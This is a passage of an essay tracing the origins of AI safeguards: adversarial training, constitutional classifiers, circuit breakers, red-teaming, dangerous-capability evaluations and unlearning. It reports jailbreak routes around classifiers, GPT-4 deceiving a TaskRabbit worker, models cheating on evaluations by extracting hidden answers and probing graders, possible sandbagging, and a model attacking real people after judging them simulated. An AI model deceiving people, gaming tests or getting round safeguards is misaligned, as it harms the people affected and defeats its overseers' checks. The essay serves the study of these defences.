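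Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a project that Christiano proposed. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, chose a simple stand-in for catastrophe. A language model added a sentence to a piece of fan fiction, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and the team retrained the classifier. Then the contractors attacked again with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

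| Average time to find a missed injury | Before adversarial training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Training doubled the work an attacker had to do, but attacks still succeeded. It made no measurable difference on ordinary story continuations, where every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. The team had hoped to build a system in which it could find no failures, and it fell well short. More encouragingly, the classifier could reject about a quarter of harmless sentences without making the stories worse, because the story model could generate another.

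The Redwood paper cites Goodfellow's 2014 paper, then Christiano and Hubinger, for the idea of adversarial training. It cites a 2019 language-processing project as its closest precedent for using human attackers. In that project, Emily Dinan and colleagues had people attack a classifier for offensive speech and trained the classifier on the successful attacks.

### Classifiers from content moderation

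Dinan's classifier was part of content moderation, a field with its own history of determined opponents. Spammers adapt their messages to get past filters, and Rando and colleagues cite a 2004 study of spam among their examples of early attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) begins its review of earlier classifiers for protecting language models with a 2023 paper on moderation by Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI. Markov's team trained a moderation service partly on text written by models and used active learning, in which a program picks the examples that people should label next. The same year, Hakan Inan and colleagues at Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that checks both users' requests and a chatbot's answers. The system Anthropic later described in *Constitutional Classifiers* also checks both.

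### Refusal training and circuit breakers

Refusal training builds the defence into the model itself. The developer collects successful attacks, from people or from other models, and fine-tunes the model to refuse them. This is a loose form of adversarial training, because the developer trains against known attacks rather than the worst attack possible under the threat model. Sharma's team found in early experiments that the training did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

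Other researchers followed the image method more closely by training a model called R2D2 against one automated attack while that attack kept adapting. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares R2D2 with the paper's own defence on versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The middle column averages ten tests, one of which used no attack. MT-Bench measures the quality of a chatbot's replies.

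| Defence | Success of the attack R2D2 trained against | Average success across ten tests | MT-Bench score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | 88.7% | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Adversarial training (R2D2) | 7.8% | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 9.8% | 7.53 |

R2D2 resisted the attack it was trained against, but another automated attack still succeeded 68.7% of the time. Its answers were also worse, though different fine-tuning may explain part of the gap. This is the most direct evidence here on whether Mądry's method works for jailbreaks. It helps, but much less against unfamiliar attacks.

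Circuit breakers act on the model's activations. Zou and his co-authors reasoned that attacks vary endlessly, but that a model has to pass through similar internal states whenever it writes something harmful. They fine-tuned the model on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. If $h_0$ is the original model's activations and $h$ the new model's, the loss is

$$c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_0, h)\big) + c_r \lVert h_0 - h \rVert$$

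The first term applies to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns harmful states into unrelated ones, and the model's answer breaks down. The second term applies to harmless text and keeps the activations where they were. All the weight is on the first term at the start ($c_r = 0$), and the two weights are equal by the end.

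On Llama 3 8B, average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. The harmless set included requests that only sound dangerous, to limit unnecessary refusals. The finished model takes no more compute to run than the original.

The method drew on more than one research community. Its closest relative is an unlearning technique, and the team included both Zico Kolter, who had written the 2017 paper on provable defences, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The method also had a problem familiar from image research. Within about a month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached a 100% attack success rate with a few changes to one kind of attack. That attack alters the numbers a model receives in place of words, which requires access to the model's internals that an ordinary chatbot user doesn't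 have. Zou's team had tested a weaker version and called this sort of attacker unrealistically strong. Schwinn's result therefore refutes the claim about worst-case attackers but provides little evidence about ordinary ones.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's defence adds two classifiers and leaves the main model unchanged. Developers first write a constitution, which here means a list of forbidden and permitted topics. The list might forbid purifying restricted chemicals and permit explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then generates requests and answers for each topic. The developers vary these through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and train the classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model generates it and can stop it partway through.

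The method borrows the word "constitution" and the use of model-written data from Constitutional AI. In both methods, developers can cover a new danger by editing the list.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, for prizes of up to $15,000. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it too strict to use.

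They then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted topics. In automated tests, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate in a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. No outside team had attacked this version, so the thousands of hours spent testing the prototype are not direct evidence of its robustness.

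Another comparison measured each safeguard's contribution on a sample of the testers' prompts. Refusal training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding the first classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many testers had softened their questions to get past the classifiers.

Testers later found ways around the two classifiers. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, or have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the question. These tricks also made the model's answers worse. Two of them lowered its score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

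Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It worked better but used 50% more compute. To offset this, they checked every exchange with a lightweight classifier and sent only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. OpenAI had already used a similar arrangement, with a quick filter for topics such as biology. In the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, the first stage is a probe, as in the cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5.1. The probe adds almost no compute because it uses activations the main model has already computed. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

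| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the first system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

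A jailbreak counted as serious if it got usable answers to more than five of eight questions. There were too few serious jailbreaks to rank the last three systems by safety, and the questions and prizes changed between rounds. The fall in cost is much better established. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests.

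Nobody in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the programme found some for the version without the probe, with considerable effort and automated tools. Rando's team had warned that layered commercial defences like these can reduce harm while making rigorous outside evaluation harder, and both points still apply.

### What carried over from image research

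Some methods from the image work transferred. Anthropic trains its classifiers on attacks that other models generate, which is adversarial training in the broad sense of finding failures and learning from them. But its classifiers lack the parts that made the image work mathematically distinctive, namely a fixed set $S$, a search for the worst input within it and a proof that the classifiers will hold. Sharma's paper discusses moderation classifiers at some length but cites neither Goodfellow's 2014 paper nor Mądry's. It doesn't cite Redwood's experiment either, which also used a classifier to filter a model's output, although the experiment's co-author Buck Shlegeris gave Sharma's team feedback.

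Academic standards for testing defences transferred more fully. Image researchers had learned to distrust any defence that its inventors had tested only against existing attacks, because a new attack designed to break it usually succeeded. Carlini, Goodfellow, Mądry and others collected principles for rigorous testing in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Cunningham's team cites when explaining why no defence is permanent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same research to chatbots with JailbreakBench, a benchmark with published attacks so that others can repeat the tests.

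Many developers of jailbreak defences ignored these lessons. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) treats jailbreaks as a problem researchers had already studied for a decade, and reports attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. Attack success also remains difficult to measure. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven small models and found that their ranking depended on the definition of a successful attack.

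Image researchers usually counted each fooled image as a failure, but Sharma's team at Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, because a novice making a weapon would need reliable help at many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but the calculation shows why a defence that sometimes fails can still be worth having.

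Concern about catastrophe motivated that choice of target, and Anthropic did the work under a policy that committed it to reducing misuse as its models improved. The alignment community therefore has a good claim to credit for the purpose of constitutional classifiers and, if Anthropic counts as an alignment employer, for building them. Academic researchers have the better claim to credit for identifying the problem and working out how to test a solution. Content moderators have the better claim for the basic design.

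## New practices from old methods: red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations

Anthropic improved its classifiers by paying people to attack them. Such testing is also a safeguard, but nobody can trace it to a single inventor, because people have looked for weaknesses in their own defences for centuries. It helps to separate methods, which are ways of finding something out, from practices, which are routines with a purpose, an owner and consequences that depend on the result. Pressing a car's brake pedal to see whether the car stops is a method, while an annual roadworthiness test is a practice, because the law requires drivers to take it at set times and forbids them to drive a car that fails.

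Red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations both use older methods. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for a system's failures, and dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could enable severe harm.

### Red-teaming before chatbots

The US military coined the term "red-teaming" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer-security specialists later adopted the term for teams that break into an organisation's systems to find out what a real attacker could do. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions a much older precedent, the Devil's Advocate, who from the thirteenth century had the job of questioning candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church.

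*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed bringing these exercises to AI. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led the report, so the alignment community has a claim to credit for the proposal. The report recommended red-teaming especially for AI-assisted hacking and for adversarial machine learning, which includes altering images to fool classifiers. It did not settle how much the skills of a security team would overlap with those needed to build AI.

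Language-processing researchers came to a similar method because they needed training data. In 2020, Emily Dinan, Jing Xu and others at Facebook followed the 2019 project on offensive speech with a larger one. Crowdworkers held about 5,000 conversations with three chatbots and tried to provoke offensive replies, and the team used the conversations to make the chatbots safer. These researchers were worried about abuse and insults, which chatbots were already producing.

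AI ethics researchers developed the audit, in which outsiders test a company's product and publish what they find. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released versions with smaller gaps, though no law required them to respond to the audit. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) cites Raji's later work in recommending both audits by outsiders and an internal testing team that is independent of the people who build the model.

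### Two experiments from 2022

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. The model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier trained to detect offensive text scored the answers. The team tried several ways of producing the questions, from asking the model for some to training it by reinforcement learning to find questions that drew offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies, as well as cases where the chatbot leaked private training data. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, but some of the method's material came from Xu's conversations.

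Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic kept human attackers but used many more of them (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". At each turn, a worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a failure and gave Anthropic labelled pairs for training a reward model. Nearly half of the 38,961 attacks targeted a single model, because the team wanted those pairs for training.

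The workers attacked four kinds of model, each in three sizes up to 52 billion parameters:

- a plain language model
- the same model with examples of good behaviour placed ahead of the conversation
- a system that wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that a reward model rated least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew and the others did not, but this trend appears only in scores from the reward model that Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on. The workers' ratings of their own success show no clear trend with size. The system that picked from 16 replies was the hardest to attack, but mostly because it was evasive. The example conversations made little difference, although they had been surprisingly effective in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used fixed prompts that didn't adapt to the model's answers as a determined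 person does.

People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. The team had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations and compared their ratings with the original attacker's. On Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the four ratings scored 0.32. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised this to 0.49, which means about 75% agreement if people would agree half the time by chance. For some attacks, nobody on the project could judge the result. For example, a crowdworker who gets instructions for a bomb usually can't tell whether they would work.

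Ganguli and colleagues called Xu's project one of the two closest to their own. They interviewed content-moderation professionals about protecting workers from distressing material, and took some of their categories of harm from moderation guidelines. Anthropic contributed larger models, a dataset roughly eight times the size of Xu's and an unusually full account of its procedures. Perez, Sam Bowman and Chris Olah were on the team, so the alignment community played a large part in this stage, but the method came from language processing, and much of the practical knowledge from moderators.

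### One word for several activities

By 2023, "red-teaming" had become the standard word for almost any test of an AI system. *STAR* (2024) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, defines red-teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. That definition covers activities with little in common.

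| Activity | Who attacks | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security test of a developer's computers | Security engineers | Getting in |
| Anthropic's 2022 experiment | Crowdworkers | A reply that the worker considers harmful |
| DeepMind's 2022 experiment | A language model | A reply that a classifier marks as offensive |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 before release | More than 50 invited experts | Help with something dangerous in the expert's own field |
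| A 2026 test of OpenAI's internal monitoring | Staff of METR and Redwood Research | A weakness that would let misbehaviour go unnoticed |

Some of these activities have conflicting goals. A security team succeeds when it finds one way in, whereas AI red-teamers, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), aim for coverage, meaning a complete view of everything that could go wrong. People rewarded for the number of successes have a reason to neglect coverage. For example, some of Anthropic's crowdworkers found a template that worked, which asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter for some group, and reused it with new groups and letters to finish more tasks per hour.

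Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent cases of red-teaming and called the term a "big-tent idea". They accept that companies may use red-teaming well in private, but say that treating it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field still has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for judging results. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the riskiest models to share the results of their red-team safety tests with the government. Until a later administration rescinded the order, this legal duty depended on a term that could mean anything from an afternoon of provocative questions to three weeks of expert work.

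It is also hard to say which group red-teaming belongs to. Gillespie and colleagues list the people who do it as salaried staff, outside experts, data-work vendors and the more than 2,000 volunteers who attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Neither academic machine learning nor the alignment community originated red-teaming as a whole. Soldiers and security engineers gave it its name and adversarial purpose, and the AI companies made it routine.

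### From ARC Evals to METR

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical organisation run by Paul Christiano, hired Beth Barnes and set up ARC Evals to explore independent tests of the most advanced models, as *ARC Evals is now METR* recounts. ARC Evals wanted to know whether a model could get money and computers, copy itself and keep going without human help. OpenAI listed this work under expert red-teaming when it described its tests of GPT-4, although the aim differed from that of crowdworkers, who had been trying to make chatbots say harmful things.

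ARC tested both GPT-4 and Claude before their general release, and METR dates ARC's public account of the work to 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4 came out. In preliminary experiments, the versions of GPT-4 that ARC tried were ineffective at autonomous replication, but ARC had no chance to fine-tune the model for the task, and fine-tuning might have made it more capable. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. It wrote messages for a worker on the site TaskRabbit and pretended to have poor eyesight. Shevlane and colleagues use the episode to warn that a test can itself cause harm. For example, a model could spread during a badly run test of its ability to do so.

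ARC Evals then built four agents by connecting GPT-4 and Claude to tools that let them act on a computer, and gave them 12 tasks related to replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In December 2023 the group left ARC and became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* turned this early work into a programme. Its 21 authors came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and policy institutes, and included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio. Shevlane and colleagues defined extreme risks by the scale of harm, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and self-proliferation, and distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as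 highly dangerous if it would be able to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful goals of its own.

Most of "Model evaluation for extreme risks", by Shevlane and colleagues, is about what should happen after a test. A worrying result might lead a developer to postpone a training run, restrict who can use the model, tighten security or warn other companies. Shevlane and colleagues compared AI models to drugs and airliners, which regulators expect manufacturers to test before sale. They observed that very few existing evaluations were aimed at extreme risks.

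### Thresholds and government testers

A capability threshold links a test result to an obligation. METR sketched the idea on its early website, where it suggested that a model that passed the threshold for autonomous replication might need strong protection against theft, close monitoring of its actions and evidence that it was aligned. In September 2023 METR published the basic components of what it called Responsible Scaling Policies, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy the same month. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents will help malicious users, uses the definition of catastrophe from Anthropic's policy: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

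By February 2025 METR had listed safety policies from eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies set the thresholds in these policies and decide whether their own models have crossed them, so the consequences of crossing one depend heavily on the companies' good faith. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before public release is an inadequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. METR now also reviews companies' risk reports and red-teams the systems that monitor their internal agents.

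Governments took up the practice in 2023, when the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In about two years the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers also attack safeguards. They found universal jailbreaks within minutes in one generation of models but needed several hours in the next. The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Through these institutes, dangerous-capability evaluations are now also run outside both the companies and the alignment community.

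### What academic benchmarks supplied

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Academic machine learning has depended on benchmarks for decades, and four of them show what the new evaluations took from this practice.

| Benchmark | Date | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 2020 | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law |
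| BIG-bench | 2022 | More than 200 tasks from about 450 contributors |
| HELM | 2022 | A common set of tests for 30 models, scored for accuracy, bias, toxicity and other qualities |
| Cybench | 2024 | 40 hacking challenges from four professional-level competitions |

Their first contribution was knowing how to build a task. A good task has an answer that a program can check, is hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and has not leaked into the training data. BIG-bench placed a unique string in its files so that developers could find those files and remove them before training. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), a report on a test of web research, includes such a string for the same reason.

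Scoring methods also came from this tradition. HELM, which Percy Liang led at Stanford, tested every model under the same conditions, because developers had often reported results on different tasks with different prompts. Cybench, also from Stanford, measured the difficulty of each challenge by how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

Elicitation means getting a model to do its best, so that testers don't mistake a poor prompt for a missing ability. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which had been available for many months before researchers showed that asking for intermediate reasoning steps made it much better at some problems. Those researchers worked at Google and were trying to improve performance. Safety testers need the same techniques because a malicious user may find a better prompt after release.

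Academic benchmarks were less useful for judging danger. ARC Evals objected that they mostly measured short, self-contained tasks, such as multiple-choice questions or programming contests, while the risk depends on what a model can do over many steps in the real world. A model may answer every question on a chemistry exam correctly and still be unable to order the equipment. Some later tests kept the exam format, including WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

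Borrowing continued in the other direction. The UK institute broke autonomous replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, such as passing identity checks and obtaining computing power, and released them as *RepliBench*. METR's original suite had only a few tasks, which made progress hard to track. Results also depend on how testers define the capability. *ANCHOR* cites work by Pan and colleagues that found self-replication in 11 of 32 systems. They tested whether a system could start a working copy of itself on a machine it already controlled, which is much easier than earning the money to rent one.

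### How METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, a specific account of how harm could occur. METR has concentrated on two. In one, AI systems automate AI research, and capabilities advance faster than anyone can make them safe. In the other, a model escapes its developer's control and supports itself.

Nobody can safely test either outcome directly, so METR looks for an ability that both would require. A model that automates research or survives alone has to complete long technical projects without help. METR therefore collects software tasks, measures how long skilled people take over each one, and has the model attempt them as an agent. In the method that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, METR then fits a curve equivalent to

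$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{h^{\beta}}{h^{\beta} + t^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The result, $h$, is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve comes from the theory of educational testing and has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model behind RLHF, but it compares a model with a task instead of comparing two answers. If $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is 11.3 hours, the model has a 92% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 25% chance at a 34-hour task.

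In the last step, testers compare the result with a threshold. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, and testers have to decide whether a model's time horizon suggests that it has reached that level. In late 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

In June 2026 METR (2026) ran the same kind of test on GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a reliable number. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it.

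| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the Critical level. In this case, benchmark scores, a familiar academic tool, supported the conclusion better than the test METR had designed for the purpose.

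The terms of access were another weakness. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its report. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

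### A new practice or a new name

The alignment nonprofits' own writing gives some support to the view that they only renamed benchmarking. Shevlane and colleagues proposed "extending this toolbox" of existing model evaluations, for which they cited HELM. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* says that robust benchmarks form the foundation of responsible AI governance. The tasks, the scoring and the elicitation all have academic precedents, and audits of face-recognition systems are a precedent for outsiders testing a company's product. But the academic precedents don't come wholly from outside the alignment community, since Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt helped create MMLU.

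This argument is right about methods but leaves out most of what changed in 2022 and 2023. Companies put high MMLU scores in their announcements, but a high score on a replication test is bad news, and the company has said in advance what it will do about it. Nobody had asked the designers of MMLU or HELM to advise on whether a model was safe to release, or given them early access to it for that purpose. The choice of what to measure was also new. An academic group looking for a useful benchmark in 2022 had little reason to test whether a chatbot could rent a server and copy itself there. Every model would have scored close to zero, but ARC Evals tested for this ability because it expected that to change.

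The alignment community therefore has a strong claim to the practice of testing for autonomous replication and for the automation of AI research. Its claim is weaker for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, which security engineers and weapons specialists had studied long before language models existed. OpenAI and its invited experts were testing GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals while ARC was testing for replication. Thresholds also have a mixed origin, since METR and Anthropic brought them to AI but drug regulators and aircraft engineers already knew the principle.

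### Models that recognise a test

Benchmark designers have always had to worry about answers leaking into training data. Alignment researchers also worried that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test. Evan Hubinger, for example, imagined a model that waited for a sign that training was over. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues listed the ability to tell testing from deployment among nine dangerous capabilities.

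By 2026 testers regularly encountered models that recognized they were being tested. While taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the stored answers. In those cases its score didn't measure its research skill. A model that recognizes a test could also do badly on purpose to stay below a threshold. This would be harder to notice, because deliberate failure looks the same as ordinary failure.

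*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests checked how an agent responds to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. Contrary to what people might expect, all six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct explanation of the test's purpose improved its results and a wrong one worsened them. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a test can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

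A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 produced a different pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempted it to. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The result may still fit OpenAI's finding, since a line that mentions "behaviour" reveals part of the test's purpose.

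Companies can now look for this awareness inside the model. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those of Claude Opus 5.5, the model's internal activity suggested that it believed it was being tested and that this belief affected a real choice. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic said little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without this information, readers can't tell whether to be more or less worried than the audit results suggest. The UK institute has begun to measure models' ability to recognise tests separately. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also examined how well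 the models could distinguish such tests from real deployment.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing in the test is real.

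## Old methods with a new purpose: unlearning and data filtering

A dangerous-capability evaluation can reveal dangerous knowledge about weapons in a model, but it doesn't remove it. Refusal training and classifiers only make that knowledge harder to reach. Unlearning removes it from a trained model, and data filtering removes the text a model would learn it from before training.

Unlearning and data filtering are both older than the concern about AI-assisted weapons. Privacy researchers developed unlearning to delete people's records, and language-processing researchers developed filters to clean up web text. Giving such a method a new purpose may or may not count as originating a safeguard. The researchers who showed that aspirin, long used for pain, could help prevent heart attacks made a discovery, but they didn't invent aspirin. A new purpose comes close to being a new technique when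 it changes what counts as success so much that the old method no longer works and researchers have to develop another.

### Deleting a person's records

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015, according to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024). In their method, the algorithm learns from a small number of totals computed from the training data, instead of the data itself. A simple spam filter, for example, can learn from counts of how often each word appears in spam. To forget one email, a program subtracts that email's words from the counts. In 2016 the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and more researchers began working on unlearning.

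A neural network doesn't learn from a few totals that can be adjusted to remove a record, so the obvious way to delete one is to retrain the network without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) introduced a method that requires less retraining. The method divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions. It also adds each shard's data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. Suppose a company has a million records in 20 shards and one customer asks it to delete their record. Only one model has seen that record, so the company retrains that model from the copy saved just before the slice containing the record. On complex tasks, the models need further techniques to stay accurate, because each one learns from only a fraction of the data.

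The goal has an exact definition. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the data and $S$ the records to delete, an unlearning procedure $U$ succeeds when

$$U(A(D), S) \sim A(D \setminus S)$$

The left side is the model after unlearning, and the right side is a model that never saw the records. Training involves some randomness, so the symbol $\sim$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Sharded training meets this definition because the retrained model hasn't seen the records. Methods that adjust a finished model take less computation but have more trouble meeting it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that the results of these methods depend on the order of the model's earlier training stages, so matching a retrained model is an ill-defined goal for them.

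### Removing an ability

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) applied unlearning to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. More than 50 people from 21 institutions wrote it, including university researchers, Dan Hendrycks and others at the Center for AI Safety, staff of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and employees of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Of the two first authors, Nathaniel Li listed both the Center for AI Safety and Berkeley, while Alexander Pan listed only Berkeley. The paper is best described as a collaboration between the two communities. It credits Cao and Yang with originating unlearning, and it credits privacy law with making the subject popular.

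The new goal is for the model to lack an ability. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) describes this as inhibiting or erasing a specific capacity so that nobody can elicit it. A model can meet this goal without meeting the privacy goal, and vice versa. A model retrained without one virology paper meets the privacy goal perfectly, but it may have learned the same facts from a hundred other papers. A model that writes nonsense whenever someone mentions viruses may lack the ability, but it fails the privacy goal because it doesn't resemble a model that never read about them. A privacy request also identifies the records to delete, whereas nobody can list every text that contributes to a dangerous skill, so the method has to generalise from samples.

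To measure the ability, Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what someone making a weapon would need, without the most sensitive details. The paper describes 4,157 questions, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) counts 3,668 in the public set.

Their unlearning method, called CUT and also known as RMU, changes the model's activations. The team first gave the original model two prompts, one saying that it was a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism and one saying that it was an expert. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a direction $h$ that points towards ignorance. If $M_0(x)$ is the original model's activations on a text $x$ and $M(x)$ the new model's, training minimises the average of

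$$\lVert M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

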